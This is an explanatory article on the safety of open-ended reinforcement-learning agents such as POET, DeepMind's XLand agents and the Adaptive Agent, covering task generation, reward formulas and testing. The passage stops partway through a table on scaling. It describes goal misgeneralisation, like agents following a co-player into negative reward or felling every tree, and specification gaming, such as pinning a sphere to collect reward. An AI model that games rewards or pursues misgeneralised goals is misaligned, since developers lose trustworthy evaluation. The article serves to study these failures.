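# Safety of open-ended learning agents trained in generated worlds

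## What open-ended learning agents are and why their goals are hard to know

An open-ended learning agent is an AI agent whose training has no final task. Software keeps producing new tasks as the agent improves, and often new worlds to do them in. Unlike a chess program, which practises only chess, an open-ended agent may train on fetching a ball in a walled yard and then on hide and seek across a hillside, and no person has to plan either game. Google DeepMind has built the best documented examples in a 3D simulation called XLand, and its Genie models now generate worlds from a line of text.

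Researchers use the term "open-ended learning" loosely. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) traced "open-ended" machine intelligence back to a 1969 text. They counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used "open-ended learning" in 2022 alone, and complained that very few papers on the subject try to define it. Some researchers place the openness in an environment that keeps presenting new problems, and others in an agent that makes up its own goals out of something like curiosity. In XLand, software outside the agent sets the problems.

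The safety problem is that the developers of such an agent know which goals they gave it and how they scored it, but can't determine from this information alone what it has learned to pursue.

### Policy, reward, episode, return

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The agent's *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action. It acts for one *episode*, a single round of play. In XLand, as Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues describe it in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a round lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. At every step a program computes a number, the *reward*: 1 if the current state of the world satisfies the player's goal, and 0 if it does not. The *return* adds these up over the episode:

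$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes early rewards count more than late ones. Without discounting, an agent that gets hold of a ball a third of the way through an XLand episode and keeps it until the end earns a return of 600. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

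An XLand agent receives a first-person view of the world and a statement of its goal. It never observes its reward, which the training algorithm uses to update its weights.

### Stated goal, reward and learned goal

Suppose an agent of this kind receives "hold the purple sphere" as part of its input, and this is its *stated goal*. The reward function is code that outputs 1 whenever the agent is holding the sphere. Suppose also that every training episode includes a second player who knows the way to the sphere, walks there and waits beside it. The agent soon earns close to the full return.

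The agent may have learned to look for purple spheres, or it may have learned to go wherever the other player goes and pick up whatever is there. Both habits earn the same return in every training episode, so the reward does not favour either. The agent's *learned goal* is what its behaviour is directed at. Identifying that goal requires changing the situation, for example by sending the other player to a yellow cube and watching what the agent does.

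*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this fairly exactly: behaviour is consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if the agent performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. Under this definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour, as two do in the example until the other player turns towards the cube. Which policy training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends to settle on) and on chance, such as its random initial weights.

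If the agent follows the other player to the cube, that is *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was correct throughout training, and the agent still navigates and picks things up well, but it pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little tuning would get it to perform the task. An agent that spins on the spot when the lighting changes has lost the ability to act competently, so its failure is not goal misgeneralisation.

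*Specification gaming* starts from a fault in the reward. For example, if the code counts the sphere as held whenever it touches the player, an agent can collect the full return by pinning the sphere against a wall and leaning on it, without holding it. The reward log doesn't reveal the problem, because it records success. With goal misgeneralisation, the log would record failure once the situation changed, but only if somebody thought to test the agent in that situation.

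Shah and colleagues studied a real example of the follower. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. It learned to copy the bot, and typically got the order right on the first try. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though in this set-up, unlike XLand's, it could observe its past rewards. It would have done better by standing still, since doing nothing or acting at random usually earned 0 or 1. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is also a failure but a much less harmful one.

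*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a smaller example, a policy in a grid world that reliably goes to the square where the goal was in training, even when the goal is elsewhere. A statistical method that compares goal-directed and mechanical explanations of behaviour classed this policy as an agent and a broken policy as a non-agent. So the difference between having the wrong goal and having no goal can be measured, at least in a small grid world.

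XLand's own agents have a similar but milder habit. Stooke and colleagues saw them seek out another player to learn about its state, whatever its goal. They present this as a sign of general ability, and it may be nothing more. But a habit that earns reward across thousands of tasks can also be mistaken for an intended goal until it stops earning reward.

### Generated worlds and the POET algorithm

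People can't build enough worlds by hand to keep such an agent learning, so developers use *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds worlds or tasks from rules and random choices, as many video games do with their levels. They combine it with an automatic *curriculum*, in which a program chooses the order and mix of tasks based on the agent's current performance. The choice matters because reinforcement learning needs some success to reinforce. If a task is far too hard, every attempt scores about the same, so the agent can't learn which actions work better. It also learns little from a task it has already mastered.

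The early model of the idea is POET, which came out of Uber AI Labs in January 2019. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, kept a population of simulated obstacle courses and a population of two-legged walkers, with one walker to each course. They began with a single flat course and an untrained walker, and then let the program repeat these steps:

1. When a walker scores 200 or more, POET may copy its course with random changes to the stumps, gaps, stairs or roughness of the ground.
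2. It tries the parent course's walker on each copy and throws out those where the score falls below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It favours the most novel of the rest. When the number of courses reaches a cap, 20 in the main experiments, the oldest drop out.
3. Every walker keeps training on its own course. The optimiser makes many slightly altered versions of the walker's weights and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored well.
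4. At intervals POET tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

After about ten days on 256 processor cores, a POET run had produced courses, and walkers able to cross them, that simpler methods could not match. On three of these courses, the same optimiser starting from scratch reached best scores of 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counted as success. Its walkers had learned to stop at the first serious obstacle because they lost 100 points if they fell. A curriculum of gradually harder courses, given the same amount of computation, also failed on the harder targets. When Wang and colleagues switched off the exchange of walkers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class. The first two comparisons are somewhat biased towards POET, since the targets were courses it had generated and solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge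 this problem, which arises because an algorithm with no preset target has to run before there is anything to compare it on.

*POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019) reports an episode from these runs that bears on the question of goals. The walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle along on bent knees, which works well enough on flat ground. POET then added stumps to a copy of the course, where the shuffling walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved that walker back to the flat course, it developed a fast upright gait and scored 349. Without transfers between courses, the shuffling walker never scored above 309. Someone who looked only at the flat course could not explain why its walker stands upright, because the walker learned to stand in a different world that the software happened to generate some hundreds of iterations earlier.

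POET was open-ended only within narrow bounds. People had chosen the kinds of obstacle and capped their sizes, and every course used the same reward formula. It gave points for moving forward, deducted small amounts for tilting the body and straining the motors, and included the penalty for a fall. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Wang and colleagues had already written in the first paper that every aspect of the environments would have to change, eventually including the reward function.

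### From POET to Genie 4

XLand went further in that direction in 2021. Its software varies the goals as well as the worlds and the other players, and generates training tasks in response to the agent's performance. The Adaptive Agent followed in 2023, trained in a successor called XLand2 that has some 25 billion task variants. These systems are designed to have no final task, but *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says that the novelty of what the Adaptive Agent could do began to level off after about a month of training, because the richness of the task space and the size of the network were limited.

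The Genie models are world models, which learn to predict what a player will observe next given the player's actions. They supply worlds for agents but are not agents themselves. Genie 1, in 2024, made 2D worlds. In December of that year, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that makes playable 3D worlds from a single image, and presented it as an unlimited source of training environments. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and runs in real time. In November 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built around a Gemini language model, which has practised in Genie worlds. DeepMind announced the latest model, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026 and released it to a small group of testers, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. DeepMind again named training environments for robots and agents among its uses. This work is connected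 to POET partly through Jeff Clune, a senior author of POET who is also listed as a contributor to Genie 2 and SIMA 2.

### The training loop in four parts

All of these systems run the same loop. A *world generator* supplies an environment, a *task setter* picks a task in it, a *reward* scores the agent's attempt, and a *learner* updates the agent's weights based on that score. The systems differ in who or what decides each part.

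| Part | Hand-designed game | POET | XLand | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World generator | Level designers | Random changes to earlier courses | An algorithm that assembles tiles and objects | Existing video games and Genie 3 |
| Task setter | The designers, once | A filter on scores and novelty; the aim is always to cross the course | A program that responds to the agent's performance | A Gemini model |
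| Reward | A scoring rule from the designers | One formula from the researchers | A check of the stated goal against the simulation | A Gemini model's estimate |
| Learner | An algorithm that researchers chose | Search over altered copies of the weights | Reinforcement learning over several generations of agents | Further training on the agent's own stored experience |

In the right-hand columns, software makes the choices by rules that people still write, which puts people one step further from any particular task. This affects the reward most. Sigaud and colleagues point out that if designers cannot anticipate the tasks, they cannot supply the reward functions in advance either, so something else has to produce them. XLand computes each reward from the stated goal. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a loop in which Gemini proposes an initial task and then estimates how well the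 agent did. That estimate can be wrong in ways that a check against the simulator's state cannot.

Even when one company builds all four parts, the parts may share very little information. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) note in *Genie 3* that the world model has no access to the agent's goal and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions. This separation matters for the purple-sphere agent because the world generator and the task setter together determine how often the other player happens to lead the way to the sphere, and both may lack any check for this coincidence.

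### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Suppose a team writes a test suite in March. In one test, the other player goes to the yellow cube, and the agent ignores that player and finds the sphere. By April, a month of training has changed the agent's weights, and the task setter is producing worlds with doors that only a second player can open, where staying close to others increases reward on nearly every task. Rerunning the March suite would show how the updated agent does on the old tests, but not how it behaves in worlds with these doors, because the suite contains none.

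A test result may describe the current agent for less than a month. Stooke and colleagues found that around 30 minutes of further training on a new task could drastically improve an XLand agent's performance on it. That finding is about skill, and it leaves open whether goals can shift as fast. They also call measuring an agent's learning progress across so many tasks an open research problem. Rui Wang, who used to leave POET running overnight, expressed similar uncertainty, saying "I don't know what to expect" in an article that UBC Computer Science (2021) carried.

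An agent can also change its own situation as it learns. Shah and colleagues placed one in a small grid world where it earned reward for chopping down trees, with no resets and no separate test phase. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent chopped too poorly to deplete the trees, and it earned more reward as it improved. Its behavior was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Then it became good enough to chop down nearly all the trees, and in most runs it did. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a version where no new trees grew once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

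A tester who checked just before the collapse would have seen the highest reward so far. It is therefore unclear how much a test run today can establish about the agent next month, when its weights will have changed and it will face tasks the software has not yet generated.

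## How XLand generates worlds, states goals and chooses tasks

In XLand, a *task* is a world, one goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players (the co-players). Stooke and colleagues write it as

$$x=\bigl(w,\ (g_1,\dots,g_n),\ (\pi_2,\dots,\pi_n)\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is the world at the start of play, $g_i$ is the goal of player $i$, and $\pi_2$ to $\pi_n$ are the co-players' policies. Player 1 is the agent in training. Games have two or three players, and each player sees only its own goal.

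The same goal can reward different habits, depending on the world and co-player the software chooses. Suppose each player's goal is to hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If the co-player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tends to knock the agent out of play on sight, the agent may do better to hide first. If walls block the way to both spheres, the agent has to remember a route.

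### The world generator

The generator starts with an empty rectangular grid and fills it with ramps, diagonal tiles and flat floor tiles at six heights. It uses the Wave Function Collapse algorithm, which repeatedly picks a cell, picks a tile for it, and adjusts the odds for the remaining cells so that neighbouring tiles fit together, until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playable area. A small fixed network then turns the map into probabilities for where each object and player will start, and the software picks sizes, colours and lighting at random.

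The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Every player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds, after which it reappears where it began the episode. A grid of nine by nine tiles has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts.

Stooke and colleagues ran a separate training process, much like POET's, to produce worlds that are hard to navigate. A single agent began in an open room with one fixed goal, to get near a particular yellow object. At intervals the program altered a world from its stock and let the agent try the new version for 100 episodes. It kept the new world if the agent scored in at least one episode but fewer than half, and removed old worlds that no longer met this standard. The stock gradually filled with worlds with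 long paths, forks, narrow ledges and hidden objects, which became the basis for the main training and the tests.

The generator never produces a training world with a pit that a player cannot escape. When the researchers built a world with such a chasm by hand, the agents fell in and stayed there. To the researchers, this suggested that the agents "assume that they cannot get trapped". The agents had learned this from their goals and rewards only in worlds where it was true.

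### The goal language and the reward

Goals consist of *predicates*, which are statements about the physical world that the simulator can check as true or false. XLand has 212 of them, all built from four relations:

- *near*: two things are at most one metre apart.
- *see*: a thing is in a player's field of view or, between two objects, a straight line joins them without obstruction.
- *on*: a player or object touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour.
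- *hold*: a player is holding an object with its beam.

The game generator can negate a predicate, join up to three predicates with "and" to make an *option*, and join up to three options with "or" to make a goal. In hide and seek, each player's goal uses only one predicate. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen by the opponent.

The reward follows directly from the goal. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when predicate $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 when it is false, then

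$$r_g(s)=\max_{i}\ \Bigl[\min_{j}\ \phi_{ij}(s)\Bigr]$$

An option's value is the minimum of its predicates' values, so it is 1 only if all its predicates are true. The goal's value is the maximum of its options' values, so it is 1 if any option's value is 1.

Take a goal that Stooke and colleagues use as an illustration: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, *or* be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. An imaginary episode of five steps might go like this:

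| Step | Agent holds purple sphere | Agent near yellow sphere | Agent sees opponent | Opponent not holding yellow sphere | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 4 both options are true, but the reward is still 1. At step 5 the agent has dropped its sphere and the opponent has picked up the other, so both options are false. The return is 2 without discounting. With XLand's discount factor of 0.99, it is $0.99^3+0.99^4\approx1.93$. The discount matters much more over a full episode, since a reward one minute (450 steps) ahead counts for about 1% of an immediate one.

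The reward formula depends only on the state of the world. If the goal is for a black cube to be near a purple one, the agent earns the same reward whether it or the co-player carried the cube there. This is convenient because the same few lines of code can score any goal the software generates. But the reward does not show whether an agent brings about its goal or has learned to stay where the goal tends to be met without its help.

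The network receives the goal in a form close to the formula itself. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the blog post that accompanied the research, describes the input as a text description, but the technical paper lists two six-by-six tables of numbers, one identifying the predicates and the other marking which of them the goal includes or negates. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* argues that it is fair to think of the agent as receiving goals, but not in language. XLand therefore avoids one source of trouble, because the agent's instructions cannot be vague in the way an English sentence can, and the reward comes from the same formula that the agent receives.

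The agent receives its goal, a camera image of 72 by 96 pixels, its acceleration, some readings about whatever it is holding and its own last action. The part of its network that chooses actions never receives the reward, so the agent has to judge from what it observes whether it has succeeded. During training, another part called the value head, which estimates future return for the learning algorithm, receives the reward from the previous step because Stooke and colleagues found that this sped up learning.

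Because the agent can't see its score, it probably can't learn the wrong goal of watching the score during play and doing whatever raises it. It can still learn to pursue a visible sign of success that is reliable only in the training worlds.

### Three tests for a training task

Most tasks drawn at random from this space are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. Random draws also cover the range of competitiveness unevenly. Stooke and colleagues define a game's *competitiveness* using the combinations of true and false predicates in which at least one player earns reward. It is the share of these combinations in which another player earns none. If one player must hold a yellow sphere and the other must be near a yellow pyramid, at least one earns reward in three of the four combinations. Only one does in two of those three, so competitiveness is 2/3. It is 1 in hide and seek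 and 0 when both players have the same goal. Games assembled at random almost never reach 1, so the generator makes small changes to a random game until its competitiveness is close to a target.

A program then decides whether a proposed task is worth training on. It runs the current agent and a control policy that presses buttons at random on the task for ten episodes each, and applies three tests. The thresholds below are examples from Stooke and colleagues, on a scale where the maximum return is 900.

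1. **The agent has not already solved it.** The probability that its return exceeds 450 must be below 0.1. With ten trials, one return above 450 is enough to reject the task.
2. **The agent does better than random play.** The probability that its return beats the random policy's by more than 2 must be above 0.9, which means in all ten trials.
3. **Random play earns little.** The random policy's average return must be below 5.

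Some invented candidates show how the tests work together:

| Proposed task | Random policy's average | Agent's ten returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the purple sphere; the co-player stands still | 1 | 500 to 800 | Fails test 1 |
| Hold the purple sphere; a skilled co-player wants it too | 1 | 40 to 350 | Accepted |
| Bring two cubes together on a high ledge | 0 | 0 in eight trials, 30 and 60 in the others | Fails test 2 |
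| Keep out of the co-player's sight | 120 | 200 to 400 | Fails test 3 |

The two cubes may come back as a proposal later, once the agent has picked up the necessary skills from other tasks.

With a threshold like 5, the third test removes tasks on which random play earns a fair amount. The goals of these tasks are often ones that the world satisfies more or less by itself, such as not being near the yellow cube. As a side effect, an agent trained this way gets very little practice with goals that it could best achieve by leaving things alone. This bias comes from a rule that seems sensible for training efficiency, and whether it matters for the agent's learned goals is an open question.

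All three tests also use only returns, so the program cannot detect why an agent succeeds. If the agent in the earlier example has learned to follow the other player instead of looking for purple spheres, a task in which that player leads the way to the sphere can pass all three tests as long as following earns a middling score.

### How populations of agents adjust the tests

A threshold that helps a beginner may hold back a stronger agent, and nobody knows the right schedule in advance. Stooke and colleagues therefore set the thresholds with *population-based training*, in which several agents learn side by side, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. After the first 500 million steps, the program compares the agents every 100 million steps. When one agent clearly does better than another, the program replaces the weaker agent's weights, settings and current training tasks with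 copies of the stronger agent's. It then changes each copied setting with a 50% chance, for example by multiplying or dividing the learning rate by 1.2 or shifting a probability threshold by 0.1.

To do this the program needs a way to compare agents. Raw returns are a poor guide, because a return of 100 may be excellent in a game where an opponent keeps stealing the sphere and poor in one where the sphere lies at the agent's feet. The researchers therefore divided the agent's score on each game by a reference score, which is the best that a mixture of already trained agents can achieve on it. They then sorted these *normalised scores* from worst to best and calculated percentiles. If an agent's 10th percentile is 80%, it reaches at least 80% of the reference score on about nine games in ten. One agent replaces another only if it is at least as good at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and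 the sum of the three is more than 1% higher. Scores above the median don't count, so an agent cannot make up for failing half the games by excelling at the rest.

This comparison uses a validation set of 2,900 world-game pairs, separate from both the training tasks and the final test. The set's reference scores change as each new batch of agents joins the mixture, so an agent's validation score could drop even if the agent stayed the same.

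### Five generations and the reversed goal

The researchers ran this whole process five times in a row and called each run a generation. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of co-players for the next. At first, this pool had contained only a player that stood still and one that acted at random. The best agent also acted as a teacher for the new agents, which were trained for the first 4 billion steps to imitate it whenever they were not already in a rewarding state.

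The first two generations trained on a different reward, which Stooke and colleagues call *self reward-play*. After an agent satisfies its goal, it next earns reward for undoing it, then for satisfying it again, and so on without a reset. In practice the program pays out whenever the ordinary reward changes:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t=\lvert r_t-r_{t-1}\rvert$$

In the five-step episode above, the ordinary rewards were 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Under self reward-play they become 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The agent earns nothing for keeping its goal satisfied at step 4, and it earns 1 at step 5, when the goal is no longer satisfied.

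Self reward-play was meant to make inexperienced agents explore. An agent that trains on the ordinary reward but can't see it might unknowingly turn a reward of 1 into 0 whenever it moves something, so it learns to touch as little as possible. Self reward-play instead rewards agents for changing things. In these generations, population-based training also favoured agents with higher *participation*, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward, even for a single step.

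After two generations, participation on the test set was 91%, but the 10th percentile score was only 23% and the median was 79%. These agents could reach a rewarding state on almost any task but were not very good at staying in it. From the third generation on, training used the ordinary reward, and scores rose quickly.

For two generations, the researchers deliberately, and with good reason, used a reward that did not measure how well the agent satisfied its stated goal. Later agents began by imitating teachers descended from agents rewarded for disturbing the world, much as POET's upright walker got its gait from a course it had since left. Some of the later agents' tendency to throw objects about when stuck may come from those early agents. Nobody has tested this, and ordinary training on hard tasks could produce the same behaviour.

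### The results and how far they reach

Stooke and colleagues give a lower bound for the size of the space. With 200 predicates and goals made of three options of three predicates each, there are more than $10^{18}$ goals and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 different worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. Those 700,000 games are fewer than one in $10^{31}$ of the possible two-player games.

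The final test used 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent played each pair with seven different co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. The generation 5 agent participated in 95% of them. Its score relative to the reference score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. The median can exceed 100% because the reference scores come from a fixed group of older agents, which the generation 5 agent outperformed on more than half the games.

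Nearly all the tasks on which the agent scored nothing required it to make the co-player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In one other task, a physics bug had put the target object out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged that a human could not do any of these tasks either. When they excluded them, the agent participated in every remaining task.

This is an impressive result, though participation requires only one rewarded step out of 900. The 82% figure is stronger evidence of broad skill, as it would be low if the agent failed at even a tenth of the games. It is harder to say how far the test goes beyond training. The generator kept the test worlds out of training and rejected any training game that matched a test game, including those that matched only after the objects' colours were swapped. But the test tasks came from the same kind of generator, with the same tiles and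 the same four relations, so the $10^{37}$ games are all about where things are and who can see or hold them.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them in turn. In the early phase, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Without task selection and self reward-play, the agent learned no meaningful policy at all. In a set-up like that of the third generation, they trained agents for 20 billion steps and compared their 10th percentile scores:

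| Change to the method | Effect on the 10th percentile score |
|---|---|
| Replace population-based training with a fixed set of eight agents | About 20% lower |
| Also replace the goal-attention network with a simpler one | About another 30% lower |
| Remove the three-test task selection, keep everything else | About 65% lower |

Choosing tasks in response to the agent contributed the most, ahead of the network design and the population. In a separate comparison, generation 4 kept training after generation 5 had begun. Generation 5 overtook it, even when both had trained for the same time, so starting over with a teacher worked better than continuing to train the same generation.

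These results measure the agents' skill, not the goals they learned. DeepMind says that "it is difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in the agents, whose behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently.

### Drift towards harder opponents and more conflict

The researchers recorded several properties of the accepted tasks throughout training. From the third generation on, the average co-player became much stronger and the games more competitive. Goals offered fewer alternative ways to earn reward, and tasks came to require more changes to the world before the agent could earn any. The third generation in particular trained in worlds with more varied path lengths.

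Stooke and colleagues call these changes in the mix of tasks "purely emergent". No threshold is defined by competitiveness or the strength of opponents, and the agents had no control over the mix.

The first two rows of the invented candidates above suggest how this could happen. As an agent improves, it soon scores above the limit on a game with a weak co-player, and the first test rejects the task. If the co-player is a strong rival instead, the agent's return stays in the middle range and the task survives. Anything that keeps a capable agent from scoring too high makes a task more likely to pass. A fight over a sphere does this, and a longer walk would too, but the test does not distinguish between them.

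The designers wanted tasks of suitable difficulty, and as a result the agent spent more and more of its training competing with capable opponents. This matters for safety because it may shape what the agent learns to want, though the effect is not obvious. Stooke and colleagues saw their agents tag other players who held an object relevant to the agents' own goal, whatever those players intended. Yet in a game built to test for conflict avoidance, later versions of the same agent avoided conflict more often than earlier ones, so more competitive training did not simply make the agent more aggressive.

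The evidence for the drift is also limited because the published curves follow only one agent from each population. The direction seems clear, but another run might drift at a different speed or along other dimensions. The researchers could also see only the changes they had chosen to record. They had no measure designed to show, for example, whether the mix had drifted towards worlds where co-players lead the way to the goal.

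### What people fixed and what the process chose

The people who built XLand picked almost none of the tasks, but they did decide a great deal else:

| Part of the system | Fixed by people | Chosen by the process |
|---|---|---|
| World generator | Tiles, physics, objects, gadgets, the absence of inescapable pits | Each layout and starting position |
| Goals | Four relations, 212 predicates, the limits on length | The goal of each player in each game |
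| Reward | The formula, and the use of self reward-play for two generations | Nothing: the formula yields it |
| Task setter | The form of the three tests, random play as the control | The thresholds, the accepted tasks, and so the levels of competition and difficulty |
| Co-players | The rule that each generation's best agent joins the pool | How those agents behave |
| Selection of agents | Normalised percentiles on the validation set | Which agents survive, and the reference scores |
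| Learner | The algorithm, the network design, the discount factor | The weights and the learning rate |

Oversight is easiest to apply to the parts in the middle column, which are short, readable pieces of code that stay the same while the tasks and the agent change. A developer can read the list of predicates to find out whether any XLand agent has ever trained on a goal about harming a particular kind of object, without inspecting each goal. A developer could also limit the share of highly competitive games with a small addition to the task setter, and the limit would hold however the thresholds changed.

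Stooke and colleagues used random play as the control policy, and remark that an agent's own past policy could be used instead, to show whether the agent has recently got better or worse at a task. A team worried about agents that just follow other players could use a policy that trails the nearest co-player. The third test would then reject every task on which a follower gets a high reward, and the second would keep only those on which the agent does better than a follower. This would remove the coincidence that makes the purple-sphere agent ambiguous, but it only works if somebody has thought of the bad habit beforehand.

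Changing the validation metric would have the widest effect, because the metric determines which agents the program copies. It currently contains only scores, so it cannot favour an agent that looks for spheres over a follower that scores equally well. Developers could add tests of such behaviour, but the process would then select agents for passing those tests, and good results would no longer be independent evidence of what the agents had learned.

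## How the Adaptive Agent learns within an episode

The XLand agents of 2021 got a single two-minute attempt at each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which gets several attempts at the same task. AdA does better on the later attempts through *in-context adaptation*, using what it has stored in its memory while its weights stay the same. This adaptation complicates safety testing, because a tester who has the weights and has watched one attempt still doesn't know how the agent will behave on its tenth.

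### Tasks with hidden rules

AdA's environment, XLand 2.0, keeps a simplified form of the goal language and adds *production rules*. A rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the simulator replaces the objects in the condition with the listed ones. A goal can therefore require an object that does not exist at the start.

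To make a single-player task, the software picks a goal and then a chain of one to four rules that produces the objects the goal needs. It then adds as many as ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only distractors. Finally, it randomly chooses whether to hide a whole rule, so that the agent sees only that a rule exists, or to hide one object or the relation in a condition.

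An episode in AdA's training consists of one to six attempts, or *trials*, at the same task. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds (75 to 300 steps). Between trials, the world returns to its starting state, except that the agent may face a different direction. The agent's memory carries over between trials and resets only when a new episode begins.

In *Wrong Pair Disappears*, a probe task that the researchers designed by hand, the goal is to hold a black cube, and there is no black cube. Of two hidden rules, one creates the cube and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. Here is how four trials of 150 steps might go, with invented objects and scores:

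| Trial | What happens | What the agent can use next time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It brings a purple sphere to a yellow pyramid, and both vanish | That pair is a dead end | 0 |
| 2 | It brings the sphere to a black pyramid instead, a black cube appears, and it holds the cube for the last 30 steps | The pair that works, and where both objects are | 30 |
| 3 | It goes straight to that pair and holds the cube for 80 steps | A quicker route | 80 |
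| 4 | It takes the quicker route and holds the cube for 100 steps | | 100 |

Bauer and colleagues saw much the same pattern in the real task. With one or two trials, AdA tried combinations and reached either the solution or the dead end. With more, it collected the right objects more efficiently, and with eight, its last-trial score was close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the probe tasks. They call the early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", a description based on the agent's movements rather than an examination of its network.

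### How training produces adaptation

The return now runs over the whole sequence of trials:

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{(j-1)T+t}\,r_{j,t}$$

Here $r_{j,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of trial $j$, $k$ is the number of trials and $T$ is the length of each. Discounting continues across trial boundaries. In the invented episode, the sum includes both the wasted first trial and the 210 points it helped the agent earn, so training can reinforce the experimenting. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning* because a slow process that changes the weights produces a faster kind of learning that leaves them unchanged.

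AdA's memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. It can use stored records of earlier steps, and the standard version covers 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, failed to adapt in these tasks.

AdA also receives its reward from the previous step, the time left and the number of trials remaining. Seeing the reward helps AdA find out whether an experiment worked, but removes the protection that the 2021 agents probably had against learning to pursue the score itself.

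The researchers tried two automatic curricula. One is a filter like that of the first XLand, except that it compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. It accepts some tasks on which the agent does worse than doing nothing, and its cap on the do-nothing score, 1.1 times the length of the trial, looks too high ever to reject a task. This seems to remove the earlier filter's bias against tasks where doing nothing is best. The main AdA agents trained with the other method, prioritised level replay. It keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent's value predictions in the last trial are least accurate, using the error as a rough estimate of regret (the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own).

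Like the later generations of XLand agents, AdA learned partly from an earlier agent for its first four billion steps, a method known as *distillation*. AdA's teacher was a smaller agent. Without distillation, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. Training the single-player AdA took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, one of them for the teacher, and its scores had not levelled off by the end.

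### The comparison with human players

The "human timescale" in the paper's title is based on a comparison between the agent and 100 people on 30 single-player probe tasks, none of which appeared in training. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of the world. A person's memory can't be reset between episodes, so each player did each probe task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Technical failures removed some results, leaving about 19 for each combination of task and number of trials.

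Scores were the reward in the last trial divided by what the fine-tuned AdA could earn, with the median taken over the tasks. Both the people and AdA scored higher when they had more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's. AdA also improved with more trials on over 80% of a separate set of 1,000 generated tasks.

AdA failed on a few tasks that people could do. In *Spacer Tool*, two objects must end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Even a successful human demonstration did not help AdA, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that the task is too different from anything in its training. People failed at one version of *Small Workstation*, which requires delicate handling of eight objects on a high plateau.

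The comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts within minutes, but it does not support ranking AdA against people, because the players complained of lag and the scoring scale came from AdA. The researchers had also used scores on the probe tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, although the agent had not trained on those tasks. AdA adapts on a human timescale, but its 100 billion training steps amount to more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps a second.

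### Scaling makes later trials matter more

Bauer and colleagues then varied the size of the network, the length of its memory and the tasks it trained on:

| What they varied | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
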